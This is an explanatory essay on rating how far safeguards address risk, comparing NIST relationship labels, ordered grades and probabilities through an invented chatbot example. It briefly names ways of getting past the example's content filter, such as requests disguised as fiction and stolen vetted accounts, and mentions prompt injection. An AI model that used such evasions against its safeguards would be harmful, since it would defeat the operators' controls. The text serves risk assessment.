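# How to state how far a safeguard addresses a risk: relationship labels, ordered grades and probabilities

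## What it means for a safeguard to address part of a risk

A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce a risk. For an AI system, it may be a filter that blocks dangerous requests, an identity check on new accounts, or a person who reviews the system's actions before they take effect. Security documents call a safeguard a control. Safeguards rarely remove a risk altogether, so whoever approves a system for use has to know how much risk remains. Engineers, auditors and intelligence analysts have developed several vocabularies for stating this, and they disagree about which one works.

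The label "partially addresses" can describe several different situations. Suppose a risk team gives the manager deciding whether to release a chatbot a table in which the row on misuse reads "content filter: partially addresses". The filter may stop most attempts of every kind, or it may stop all attempts of one kind and none of another. It could also be that nobody has tested the filter and the team is guessing from the product description.

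Real tables have this problem too. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* compares two catalogues of controls: one for AI from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and a general one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One entry, on three NIST controls, reads "These partially address AI model integrity." The site places 43 of the 243 AI requirements in a "partial" band of 40–64% and 161 in a "substantial" band of 65–84%. The percentages are experts' weightings of how well one catalogue covers the other and are not based on counts of attacks. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) gives a similar table for the next version of the Alliance's catalogue. Of that version's 247 controls, 50 show no gap against the European Union's AI Act, 112 show a partial gap and 85 show a full gap. Bregkou expects many of those gaps, because the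 Act does not prescribe infrastructure security. The table is useful for planning compliance work, but a manager would be wrong to read "partial gap" as "part of the danger remains".

### Risk before and after

Risk managers distinguish the risk before a safeguard from the risk after it. NIST's *Inherent Risk* glossary entry defines the first as the risk to an organisation when management has taken no direct or focused action against it. NIST's *residual risk* entry defines the second as the portion that remains once security measures are in place.

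Hardly any organisation starts with no safeguards. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) therefore works mostly with "current risk", the risk that management has already reduced to some extent, and adds a "target residual risk", the level the organisation would like to reach. Its template for a risk register, an organisation's list of its risks with ratings for each, has columns for the present likelihood and impact of each risk. An organisation that also wants to record residual risk has to add it to the template.

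The distinction matters legally because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risk until the remaining risk, for each hazard and for the system as a whole, is "judged to be acceptable" (European Commission's *Article 9* page). According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for one large group of these systems. Article 9 calls for tests against "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, but it does not prescribe a scale for stating the remaining risk, so someone has to choose one.

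### An invented example

A made-up case helps here because all its facts are known. Suppose that people try to misuse the company's chatbot 100 times a year. In 60 of those attempts, they ask outright for something harmful. In 30, they disguise the request, say as fiction or as a series of innocent-looking questions. In the other 10, they use accounts stolen from vetted customers, for whom the company has switched the filter off.

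| Kind of attempt | Attempts a year | Share the filter stops | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 60 | 95% | 57 | 3 |
| Disguised requests | 30 | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| Stolen accounts | 10 | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| All attempts | 100 | 72% | 72 | 28 |

If the filter is the only safeguard, the inherent risk is 100 successful attempts and the residual risk is 28. "Partially addresses" accurately describes the filter, but it could refer to any of four things.

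**Coverage** is the share of the ways a harm can happen that a safeguard acts on at all. It is the simplest of the four measures, but it still depends on what one counts. The filter acts on two of the three routes, but on 90 of the 100 attempts.

**Effectiveness** is how often the safeguard works on the ways of causing harm that it covers. The filter stops 72 of the 90 attempts that reach it, or 80%. Multiplying coverage by effectiveness gives the overall result, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A filter that covered every attempt and stopped 72% of them would have the same overall result, as would one that covered 72% of attempts and stopped all of those. The company would want to know which it had, because a better filter would help only with disguised requests, and tighter account security only with stolen accounts.

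**Dependence on other safeguards** is easier to overlook. The 95% for direct requests may hold only because a separate rule suspends an account after one blocked request. Without that rule, if each person tried five times with an independent 5% chance of success on each try, about 23% would get through, or roughly 14 of the 60 instead of the 3 in the table. How much a new safeguard helps also depends on the existing ones. Suppose the company hires a reviewer who, working alone, would catch half of the disguised requests. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the filter's, the 15 disguised requests that now get through fall to seven or eight. If both miss the same requests, all 15 still get through, and if the reviewer catches every request the filter misses, none do. The yearly total could therefore be anywhere from 13 to 28, and the manager could not narrow that range by rating each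 safeguard separately. The AI Act touches on this by requiring providers to consider how the effects of its requirements may interact.

**Confidence** is how well the evidence supports a statement, which differs from how likely the event is. The 50% for disguised requests could come from a test in which the filter stopped 10 out of 20, or 1,000 out of 2,000. A standard 95% interval runs from about 30% to 70% for the small test and from about 48% to 52% for the large one. With the small test, the forecast of the yearly total should be a range from 22 to 34, even if every other figure in the table is exact. Neither interval accounts for the chance that the testers' disguises were clumsier than those of real attackers, which may well be the larger worry.

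### Which arithmetic each kind of rating permits

People who receive ratings tend to average the grades of ten safeguards, or multiply a score for likelihood by a score for impact. Whether the result means anything depends on the kind of scale. The usual classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), a psychologist's response to a British committee that had spent years failing to agree on whether anyone could measure human sensation. Stevens argued that there are several kinds of measurement, and that each permits different operations.

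On a **nominal** scale, the numbers or words are only names, like the numbers on football shirts, so one can do little more than count the items with each name and find the most common. An **ordinal** scale ranks its entries but sets no fixed distance between them, as with the hardness of minerals, so one can also find a median. An **interval** scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so one can take averages but cannot call one temperature "twice as hot" as another. A **ratio** scale has equal steps and a true zero. Stevens's main example is counting, where every ordinary operation is valid. For example, 28 successful attempts are half as many as 56, and two products with 28 each have 56 between them.

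Most words for partial safeguards belong to the lower two of Stevens's scales, nominal and ordinal. "Intersects with" names a kind of link, while "minimal", "partial" and "significant" form a ranking. Averaging a ranking can mislead. If these grades are scored 1, 2 and 3, a product with safeguards graded minimal, minimal and significant averages about 1.7. A product with three safeguards graded partial averages 2, so it looks better protected. But the grades fix only the order, so scores of 1, 2 and 10 are just as valid. With those scores the averages are 4 and 2, and the first product looks better protected. The median grades are minimal for the first product and partial for the second under either scoring. Hand's *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) states Stevens's principle in general form: the only statistics to use are those that stay the same when one legitimate way of assigning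 the numbers replaces another.

Stevens granted that averaging ranks often leads to fruitful results and saw little point in outlawing it, though the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. Statisticians have disputed his whole scheme for decades, and Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* objects to its use as a guide for choosing statistical methods. The warning still holds when someone attaches numerals to a judgement and a later reader takes them for quantities. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of controls that its publisher has mapped to NIST's guidance on AI risk, prints a "strength of relationship" beside each link. Various rows marked "Intersects With" have a 5 or an 8, and one marked "Subset Of" has a 10. This does not justify concluding that an 8 is 60% stronger than a 5. The same caution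 applies to the average coverage of 74.4% that Open Security Architecture reports, which makes sense only if the experts' step from 40% to 50% is as large as their step from 80% to 90%.

### Four true descriptions of one filter

Go back to the chatbot. An assessor could describe its filter in at least four ways, all of them defensible.

"Intersects with" is one of NIST's labels for links between documents. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) applies it when two concepts overlap but each includes content that the other lacks. If the filter also blocks spam, which is unrelated to this risk, the label fits, because the filter addresses only part of the risk and also does something else. It would fit equally well if, apart from spam, the filter stopped only one disguised request a year. The label does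 not indicate effectiveness or confidence, or which route remains open.

A manager who reads the label "partial" knows that some of the risk remains, but not whether the safeguard misses a whole route or fails some of the time on every route. The label would be equally true of a safeguard that stopped 5 of 100 attempts and one that stopped 95.

"Significant" is also fair, since the filter stops nearly three-quarters of all attempts. Two careful assessors could therefore choose different grades from the same table on a scale of minimal, partial and significant. One might write "partial" because of the stolen accounts, while the other writes "significant" because of the total. They would disagree only about what the grade is supposed to measure.

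"72% fewer successful attempts" is the most exact of the four and can be used in arithmetic, but it omits the original number of attempts and the evidence behind the figure. A 72% reduction leaves 28 successes out of 100, but 2,800 out of 10,000. The figure also depends on the mix of attempts as well as the filter. If word spreads that stolen accounts work, next year's hundred attempts might be 20 direct requests, 40 disguised ones and 40 through stolen accounts. Then 1 direct request, 20 disguised ones and all 40 attempts through stolen accounts would get through, 61 in total, even though the filter works as well as before.

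The AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a percentage of attempts is a percentage of the risk only when the attempts are equally harmful. Somebody has to check that they are, because people who go to the trouble of stealing a vetted account may have worse plans than people who simply ask. Suppose a successful direct request does 1 unit of harm, a disguised one 2 and a stolen account 10. Without the filter, the yearly harm is 60 + 60 + 100 = 220 units. With it, the harm is 3 + 30 + 100 = 133 units, so about 60% of the harm remains although only 28% of the attempts succeed. If direct requests instead did 10 units each and the other attempts 1, only about 9% of the harm would remain.

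### Five positions

Five schools of practice have grown up around this problem.

- Supporters of relationship labels want the assessor to name the kind of link between a safeguard and a risk, such as "subset of" or "supports", and to claim nothing about its size.
- Supporters of ordered grades, the usual currency of risk registers and of the coloured grids known as risk matrices, think a ranking gives decision-makers the comparison they need without precision that the evidence cannot bear.
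- Supporters of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, hold that no single word or number can carry the reasons, so the assessor should write the reasons out.
- Supporters of probabilities reply that only a number lets people combine several safeguards, compare the result with a limit, and find out later whether the assessor was right.
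- Supporters of words with agreed number ranges, a practice familiar from intelligence analysis, want to keep everyday terms such as "likely" but fix what each one means, with a separate statement of confidence beside it.

Relationship labels, ordered grades and probabilities differ on three questions: whether readers understand a statement as its writer meant it, whether assessors working separately from the same evidence reach the same statement, and whether the person making the decision can act on it. A vocabulary may do well on one question and badly on another. Two assessors might readily agree that a chatbot's filter "intersects with" the risk of misuse, but this would not help a manager decide whether to release the chatbot.

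## The case for labels such as subset, intersects and supports

Many control mappings, the tables that link items in one document to items in another, have no labels. Scarfone and colleagues describe a typical row that links a standard's "Identity Governance" control to NIST's control on account management. A reader learns only that the two are related. They could be equivalent or merely overlap, or one could be a component of the other or a prerequisite for it. The row saves a little time by pointing to the right page, but the reader still has to open both documents and work out how the controls are related, which the person who made the row had presumably already done.

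A relationship label records an assessor's conclusion in a word or two, without requiring the assessor to invent a number. Suppose a chatbot company has not yet tested its filter. An assessor has no basis for writing "72%", but can still compare the filter's specification with a requirement on blocking harmful content and report that the specification includes everything in the requirement. Anyone can check this by comparing the two texts, and a single item missing from the specification would refute it.

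Before starting, a mapper following NIST's method should also write down who will use the table and why, what kinds of item it will link and in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that other experts review a sample, since mappers have biases and may not apply the labels consistently.

### Four styles of mapping

The method offers four styles, and the mapper picks one based on the table's purpose. The simplest, the concept crosswalk, records only that two items are related. Scarfone and colleagues consider it good enough for pointing readers to further information, or for a first draft that a working group can agree on before anyone specifies how the items are related. A structural mapping records a document's existing hierarchy, in which one item is the parent of another. Such a mapping is hard to dispute, but it does not show whether the child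 is necessary to the parent.

Set theory mapping and supportive mapping matter more for partial safeguards, because they characterise links between items that different people wrote for different purposes. Set theory mapping has five labels:

| Label | Meaning, for item A compared with item B |
|---|---|
| Subset of | B contains everything in A, and more |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B, and more |
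| Equal | A and B have the same content, perhaps in different words |
| Intersects with | A and B share some content, and each has some that the other lacks |
| No relationship | A and B share nothing |

Any two non-empty sets stand in exactly one of these relations. This is an advantage over "partially addresses", which careful people could apply to almost anything.

Set labels are hard to apply to controls because controls are sentences, and a mapper has to decide what a sentence contains before treating it as a set. NIST therefore requires a rationale with every label. A syntactic rationale compares the two items word for word, a semantic rationale compares their meanings, and a functional rationale compares the results of carrying them out.

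Comparing wording rather than meaning can change the label. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework contain almost the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, but the first refers to "users" and the second to "individuals". The sentences intersect if compared by wording, because each has a word that the other lacks. If compared by meaning, they are equal when both words refer to the same people, and the security sentence is a subset of the privacy sentence when users are only some of the individuals.

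### What "supports" adds

Supportive mapping records whether doing one thing helps to achieve another. Item A supports item B when applying A, alone or with other things, achieves B in whole or in part. The reverse label is "is supported by". Other labels cover identical wording, equivalent meaning, no relationship and contradiction ("contrary"). Set relations cannot express a contradiction. If one control requires the chatbot company to keep all conversations for a year so that reviewers can trace misuse, and another requires it to delete them after 30 days for privacy, a mapper using sets could only report some degree of overlap.

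A mapper can add one of three properties to "supports":

- "Example of" means that A is one way of achieving B, and that other ways exist. A content filter is an example of a measure against harmful answers, since the company could also train the model to refuse.
- "Integral to" means that A is a component of B, and that nobody can achieve B without it. Checking identity documents might be integral to vetting customers.
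- "Precedes" means that A has to be in place before B can start, without being part of B. Vetting a customer precedes switching off the filter for that customer.

Unlike a percentage, these properties show a manager whether a safeguard can be replaced. If a budget cut removes a safeguard that is integral to a goal, the goal fails, but if the safeguard was only an example, the company can look for a substitute. The same component can have different properties for different goals. In one mapping that Scarfone and colleagues reproduce, a certificate authority, which signs digital certificates, is an example of support for managing credentials but is integral to binding those credentials to a device's identity. Each row of that mapping also has a sentence explaining the choice of label, which is arguably as useful as the label itself.

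### One pair of controls, two opposite labels

NIST has built the set relations into OSCAL, its machine-readable format for controls. *OSCAL Control Layer* gives an example with two controls about TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. The looser control reads "Implement TLS", and the stricter one reads "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above".

Under the syntactic rationale, the looser control is a subset of the stricter one. An assessor checks "Implement TLS" by confirming that TLS is present, but must also test the version to check the stricter control. Under the functional rationale, the looser control is a superset, because any of four versions (1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3) satisfies it and only two of them satisfy the stricter control.

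Both labels are defensible. Adding a requirement to a control can reduce the number of systems that meet it but cannot increase that number. A mapper who compares requirements and a mapper who compares acceptable systems will therefore give opposite labels whenever one control is a stricter version of another. NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.0 XML Format Reference* defines "superset of" in terms of requirements. This definition is hard to reconcile with the functional label in NIST's own example, because "Implement TLS" does not contain the requirement about versions.

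The reversal carries over into statements about support. Scarfone and colleagues provide a table for converting set relations automatically:

| Set relation | Supportive relation |
|---|---|
| Subset of | Supports (integral to) |
| Equal | Equivalent |
| Superset of | Is supported by (integral to) |
| Intersects with | No conversion |

This table converts the syntactic label into the statement that "Implement TLS" supports "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above" and is integral to it. That is correct, because no system can run version 1.2 without running TLS. The functional label reverses the direction of support, so the stricter control supports "Implement TLS" and is integral to it.

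The reversed direction makes some sense, since a company that installs version 1.2 has implemented TLS. But "integral to" is wrong here, because it would mean that nobody can implement TLS without version 1.2 or above, and a company that installs version 1.0 has also implemented it. The right property is "example of", which the conversion table never produces. Scarfone and colleagues caution that the context of a mapping may affect how to convert it, and here a program that converted the mapping without using the rationale would produce a false statement.

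Such a mistake could matter in an audit. NIST suggests that an accurate mapping can save money by letting assessors infer results for one set of controls from results for another. An assessor who sees that "Implement TLS" is a "superset of" the stricter control might assume it covers everything in that control and more, and carry over a pass. If the company runs TLS 1.0, that pass is wrong, because a pass carries over safely only from the stricter control to the looser one.

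### Where overlap stops the reasoning

Some labels let a reader combine rows. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, all under the same rationale, then A is a subset of C. "Intersects with" labels can't be combined this way, and they are the only overlap labels that can't be converted into support using NIST's table. "Intersects with" shows that two items overlap, but not what they share or whether the shared part helps to achieve anything. Scarfone and colleagues suggest either deleting the label, which leaves a bare crosswalk, or having an expert look at the pair again. They recommend set theory mapping mainly where few of the links will be "intersects with".

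Knowing that one safeguard intersects with a second, and the second with a third, is not enough to determine whether the first and third overlap. In the chatbot example, the filter acts on direct and disguised requests. Suppose a reviewer acts on disguised requests and stolen accounts, and a login check acts on stolen accounts and accounts opened by spammers. The filter intersects with the reviewer, and the reviewer intersects with the login check, but the filter and the login check have nothing in common. If the login check is replaced with a system of account bans that acts on stolen accounts and direct requests, both labels stay the same, but the filter and the bans now overlap on direct requests.

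Even "subset of" doesn't always show how two documents relate when a reader compares them through a central catalogue. The Secure Controls Framework has mapped about 60 laws, standards and frameworks to its own list of controls, so a reader can look up a control that two laws share. But if a clause from each law is a subset of that control, the clauses could be identical or have no content in common, just as France and Poland are both parts of Europe but don't overlap.

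Overlap also determines how much two safeguards cover together. Suppose there are 100 routes to some harm, and each of two safeguards acts on 60 of them. Together they cover 60 + 60 − overlap. The overlap is at most 60, when both act on the same routes, and at least 20, because only 100 routes exist. The two safeguards therefore cover between 60 and 100 routes, leaving between 0 and 40 open. In general, if the safeguards cover *a* and *b* routes out of 100, the total is at least the larger of *a* and *b*, and at most *a* + *b* or 100, whichever is smaller.

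If two safeguards each cover 60 of 100 routes, together they cover between 60 and 100. A label can narrow this range. "Equal" fixes the total at 60. "Subset" can also fix the total. If one safeguard covers 30 routes and is a subset of another that covers 60, together they cover 60. The smaller safeguard adds no coverage, though it may still catch what the larger one misses on those routes. For the original pair, "intersects with" excludes only the case where both safeguards act on exactly the same routes, so the range shrinks only to 61–100. The label doesn't justify treating the safeguards as independent, which would give a total of 84 routes (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84).

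The remedy is to map smaller pieces. NIST advises mapping the individual statements within a control where possible, because this allows more inference than "intersects with". The risk team could replace the chatbot's single row on misuse with three. The filter would support the goals of stopping direct requests and disguised ones, and would have no relationship with the goal of stopping stolen accounts. The manager would then see which route to misuse the filter does not address. This takes no measurement and is probably the best use of labels for a release decision.

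Assigning these labels is laborious. Scarfone and colleagues imagine a document with 10 high-level concepts, 100 mid-level ones and 1,000 at the lowest level. They warn that mapping all 1,000 may take far more time than is practical and give readers detail they do not want.

### Comparing documents and reducing danger

Finer rows still do not show how well a safeguard works. "Supports" covers help in whole or in part, so, like "partial", it does not show how much the safeguard helps. The properties do not show this either, since a login check can be integral to account security and still fail most of the time. (In a safety case, where evidence supports a claim, "supports" has a different meaning.) A reader also cannot safely chain partial support. The filter may support blocking harmful answers, and blocking them may support compliance with a law, but the relevant part of the law might concern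 only answers to children, for whom the filter works badly. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

A more basic limit, which NIST acknowledges, is that its labels compare one piece of prose with another. Scarfone and colleagues note that someone who studies the cybersecurity risks of a particular technology cannot use the approach to map the technology's components to the threats and countermeasures in NIST's catalogues. They invite experts with such needs to propose a custom style. The manager who has to release the chatbot needs to compare a control with an attack. A functional rationale comes closest to this, because it concerns what happens when people carry out a control, but it still compares one control with another.

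Dhiman (2026) argues in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the control-level crosswalks now common in AI governance are incomplete and in places misleading. The argument concerns the EU's AI Act, which is binding law; NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance; and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, against which organisations can choose to be certified. The Act applies to particular AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, while the ISO standard applies to an organisation's internal processes. A company could therefore hold an ISO certificate for its oversight procedures and still sell a product that breaks the Act's rules on oversight, even though a crosswalk links the two provisions.

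The documents also differ over what counts as risk. Under the Act, a credit-scoring system is high-risk because that use appears on a list. An assessor following NIST's framework would measure the risk in context and might find that little risk remains. Dhiman proposes that companies record the two results separately in a shared register, so that a low measured risk never replaces the legal classification. Nobody has yet tested this scheme in practice, but the objection to crosswalks does not depend on it.

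A labelled mapping helps a compliance team that must satisfy five overlapping frameworks avoid doing the same work five times. Supporters of labels could fairly argue that they were never meant to measure risk. The labels become a problem when someone has to use the same table to judge how much risk is left.

### Scores for strength, confidence and coverage

Several publishers have tried to make labels more informative by adding numeric scores. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* asks mappers to rate each link from 1 to 10, where 1 is nominal, 5 is moderately strong and 10 is strong. In practice, mappers give a 10 when the two items are equal or when the outside document's item is a subset of the framework's control, so a 10 mostly repeats the label. The score is more informative for "intersects with", where it records the mapper's impression of how much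 the items share.

The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025) maps NIST's guidance on generative AI to the framework's own controls. One row compares a NIST item that calls on organisations to understand, manage and document the legal requirements that involve AI with a control that calls for mechanisms to identify and implement relevant statutory, regulatory and contractual controls. The relationship is labelled "intersects with", with a functional rationale and a strength of 5. The label seems reasonable because the control also covers contracts and laws unrelated to AI. But the score does not show which part of NIST's item the control leaves uncovered, and it would be the same however well or badly a company implemented the control.

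OSCAL lets the author of a mapping record confidence, as high, medium or low or as a number from 0 to 1, and coverage, as a number from 0 to 1. A risk manager could easily misread both terms. Confidence is how sure the author is that the mapping is correct, so a value of 0.9 does not indicate whether a safeguard works. Coverage is the share of items in the target document that the source document matches, so it is a share of requirements, not of the routes to a harm.

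The coverage figure is also loosely defined. According to NIST, an equal or equivalent item counts in full, and a "subset of" or other partial match counts as "an appropriate fraction". The default method for choosing the figure is called "arbitrary", meaning an estimate with no strict formula. Suppose a target document has ten requirements, of which six have an equal match and four a partial one. The same mapping has a coverage of 0.7 if each partial match counts as a quarter, 0.8 if it counts as a half, and 0.96 if it counts as nine-tenths.

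OSCAL's qualifier field is less conspicuous but may give the manager more to act on than a coverage figure. It lets the mapper describe, in ordinary prose, a condition that has to hold for the relationship to be satisfied or an incompatibility that affects it. For the chatbot, the mapper could write that the filter meets the requirement except on vetted customers' accounts, where the company has switched it off.

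NIST also warns against inferring anything from what a mapping leaves out, because nobody can quantify how complete or granular a mapping is. A missing link could mean that the mapper found no relationship, never looked for one, or found a weak one and dropped it, since Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships. In OSCAL, a mapper can reduce this ambiguity by recording "no relationship" explicitly and listing the controls left unmapped. Without those records, readers who follow NIST's warning can't treat blanks in the table as gaps, though that is the most natural way to use the table.

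### The gaps between AI frameworks

The Cloud Security Alliance's comparison of its AI Controls Matrix with five other frameworks (Bregkou, July 2026) counts gaps. The rows below cover BSI AIC4 (a German catalogue for AI cloud services), ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 (a certification for AI agents), the AI Act, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with its guidance on generative AI.

| Framework | Alignment | Full gap | Partial gap | No gap |
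|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | Highest | 3 (1%) | 34 (14%) | 210 (85%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | High | 5 (2%) | 97 (39%) | 145 (59%) |
| AIUC-1 | High | 104 (42%) | 73 (30%) | 70 (28%) |
| EU AI Act | Moderate | 85 (34%) | 112 (45%) | 50 (20%) |
| NIST | Lower | 110 (45%) | 119 (48%) | 18 (7%) |

Every row adds up to 247, the number of controls in the Alliance's own catalogue. The analysis identifies where that catalogue goes beyond the other framework, so a full gap is an Alliance control with no counterpart there. The 34% for the AI Act therefore does not measure how much of the Act a company would miss if it adopted the Alliance's controls. Measuring that would require going through the Act's requirements and looking for a matching control for each. A catalogue that contained every requirement in the Act plus a thousand unrelated controls would show an enormous gap in this analysis, even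 though a company that followed it would miss nothing in the Act.

AIUC-1 has a full gap for 42% of the controls, more than the AI Act does, yet its alignment is rated "High" and the Act's "Moderate". Bregkou explains that AIUC-1 takes a similar approach to security controls, and that 97 of its 104 full gaps are deliberate. They concern matters such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 leaves to two established security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Without those 97 controls, 150 remain, and only 7 of them, about 5%, are full gaps. Excluding the 97 is sensible for a company that already meets both standards, but a start-up that meets neither still has those gaps.

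Bregkou excuses NIST's framework on much the same grounds, since it also leaves infrastructure security to a companion catalogue, but NIST's alignment rating is still "Lower". The ratings do follow the order of the "no gap" column, but they would be harder to defend if partial matches earned some credit. With half credit for each partial match, AIUC-1 scores 106.5 out of 247 and the AI Act scores 106, or 43% each. If a partial match is worth more than about 51% of a full one, the Act scores higher.

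Counting also gives every control the same weight. The seven full gaps that AIUC-1 does not leave to other standards include a control against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. That gap might matter more to a company with a public chatbot than all 97 others.

### From AI risks to AI safeguards

IBM researchers have built Risk Atlas Nexus, a tool that supplies the kind of link NIST's method lacks. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of open-source programs that hold several published lists of AI risks in one network. The network connects risks to two kinds of mitigation. Detectors are programs that run beside an AI system and look for problems such as social bias or prompt injection. Recommended actions are procedural steps, which the researchers took from NIST's framework.

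*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the tool that comes with nine lists of risks. A user describes a planned product, such as a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms, and a language model proposes the risks that apply. If the user selects "confabulation", a model's tendency to state falsehoods confidently, the tool shows a definition, similar risks from other lists, and related controls and tests.

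The tool links risks across lists using the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM), whose labels resemble NIST's. IBM uses close matches for sufficiently similar concepts, broad and narrow matches for hierarchies, and related matches for looser associations. A sample file in IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* links "Violent Crimes" to "Harmful output" as a related match, though one might have expected a hierarchical label, since content about violent crime is presumably one kind of harmful output.

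Each row in the sample also records who made the link, when, and on what basis, which improves on an anonymous crosswalk. This record matters because the tool can propose links automatically, by comparing texts or using a language model, and IBM calls human verification of the results essential.

These labels apply to links between one risk and another. The link from a risk to a control is vaguer. Vejsbjerg and colleagues define a risk control as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", so a link does not guarantee that the control reduces the risk. The developer of the medical chatbot gets a list of controls to consider, with no indication of how much confabulation would remain after implementing them.

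Documents on AI safeguards often lack even a link of this kind. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the documents link their mitigations to risks explicitly, two do so implicitly by mentioning a risk in the description of a mitigation, and four do not do so at all. The seven with explicit links contain 539 of the mitigations, or 65%, which is somewhat larger than their share of the documents. The four without any link contain only 71 mitigations, but they include the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a prominent survey of the field.

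Saeri and colleagues regard a fuller mapping of mitigations to risks as a critical next step, because mitigations are harder to select or evaluate without one. They do not evaluate effectiveness, cost or interactions between mitigations in their catalogue. One explicit link they cite pairs the control "implement AI alignment validation system" with the risk that an AI pursues goals that conflict with human goals. A developer can learn from this link which risk the control addresses, but would need test results to know what share of misaligned models it catches.

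## The case for ordered grades such as minimal, partial and significant

Unlike a relationship label, an ordered grade gives a manager a rough idea of how much a safeguard helps. Any reader can see that "significant" is better than "partial". Assessors can grade a new product before anyone has collected statistics on attacks. They can also grade it against a threat instead of a document.

Whoever designs a scale can write criteria for each grade. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) adapted a severity scale from Britain's National Health Service. On their scale, an injury of medium severity lengthens a hospital stay by 4 to 15 days, and one of high severity by more than 15, so two nurses who disagree about the grade can check the number of extra days.

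### Rating safeguards against attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers have done to computer systems in real incidents. Each technique is one kind of behaviour, and many have sub-techniques. Phishing, for example, has separate sub-techniques for malicious attachments, malicious links, messages through other services and phone calls.

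MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has graded the security features of several platforms, including Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, against these techniques. Assessors who follow its *Methodology Overview* list a platform's security features, read the documentation for each, identify the techniques it can mitigate, grade it and record the result. This is fairly quick because it relies on documentation and requires no staged attacks, but a grade can be no more accurate than the vendor's description of its product.

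The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scoring Rubric* has separate criteria for preventing an attack, detecting it and responding to it:

| Grade | Protect | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low coverage | Low or uncertain coverage | Gives an analyst more information, such as a label on an event |
| Partial | Medium to high coverage, acting within hours or days | Medium to high coverage, with slow action or with unknown or mediocre accuracy | Contains the incident, for example by disabling an account |
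| Significant | High coverage, acting within seconds or a few minutes | High coverage, acting just as fast, with few false alarms and few misses | Removes the threat, for example by forcing a password change |

The grades for protection and detection depend on coverage, timing and accuracy. MITRE defines coverage as a feature's ability to mitigate the behaviour in the catalogue, so it combines the share of attacks the feature acts on with how often it works on them. The temporal factor is how often the feature runs, and accuracy is its rate of false alarms and misses. Low coverage normally caps the grade at minimal, whatever the other factors. This is sensible because a scanner that acts on only 2% of attacks leaves the rest unaddressed, however fast it reacts.

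Accuracy is a factor only in the grade for detection. Read literally, the criteria for protection would allow a grade of "significant" for a chatbot filter that instantly refused every message, including harmless ones. An assessor could object, because the Center describes its list of factors as incomplete, but the written criteria would not require it. The criteria for detection also mix performance with confidence. A grade of "partial" may mean that a detector is known to be mediocre or that its accuracy is unknown.

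A technique's grade depends on its sub-techniques. If a feature gives significant protection against most of them, the technique is graded "significant". If it protects strongly against one but leaves most of the others unaddressed, the technique is graded "minimal". An email scanner that reliably blocks malicious attachments but ignores links, other messaging services and phone calls is therefore graded "significant" for attachments but "minimal" for phishing as a whole. The overall grade is low because a phisher whose attachments are blocked can send a link instead.

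The Center discourages "minimal" for a single sub-technique. If a feature could technically help but nobody would use it for that purpose, assessors should leave it out of the mapping. A missing entry may therefore mean that the feature helps a little or not at all.

### Grading the chatbot's filter

Suppose an assessor treats misuse of the invented chatbot as a technique with three sub-techniques: direct requests, disguised requests and stolen accounts. The filter stops 95% of direct requests as they arrive, so the assessor grades it "significant" for protection against them. It also stops half of the disguised requests as they arrive. No row of the table quite fits this, because "partial" goes with action within hours or days and "significant" requires high coverage, but "partial" seems the sensible choice. The filter does nothing about stolen accounts, so it gets no grade for them.

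The filter gives significant protection against only one of the three sub-techniques of misuse, which should lower its grade for misuse as a whole. The Center lets the assessor decide by how much. The filter gives some protection against one of the other two sub-techniques, so "partial" is probably the right overall grade.

That result depends on how the assessor divides up the attacks. Suppose the catalogue split stolen accounts into guessed passwords, phished passwords and logins bought from an insider. The filter would do nothing against three of the five sub-techniques, so the rule would point to "minimal", even though the filter would still stop 72 of the 100 attempts.

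The separate grades are more useful to the manager than the overall one. They show that nothing protects against stolen accounts, as a finely divided control mapping would, but they also roughly indicate that the filter is weaker against disguised requests. The respond column can help the manager decide what to buy next. Suspending a stolen account would count as partial because it contains the damage, while forcing a password change would count as significant because it locks the thief out.

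### From inherent to residual risk in a register

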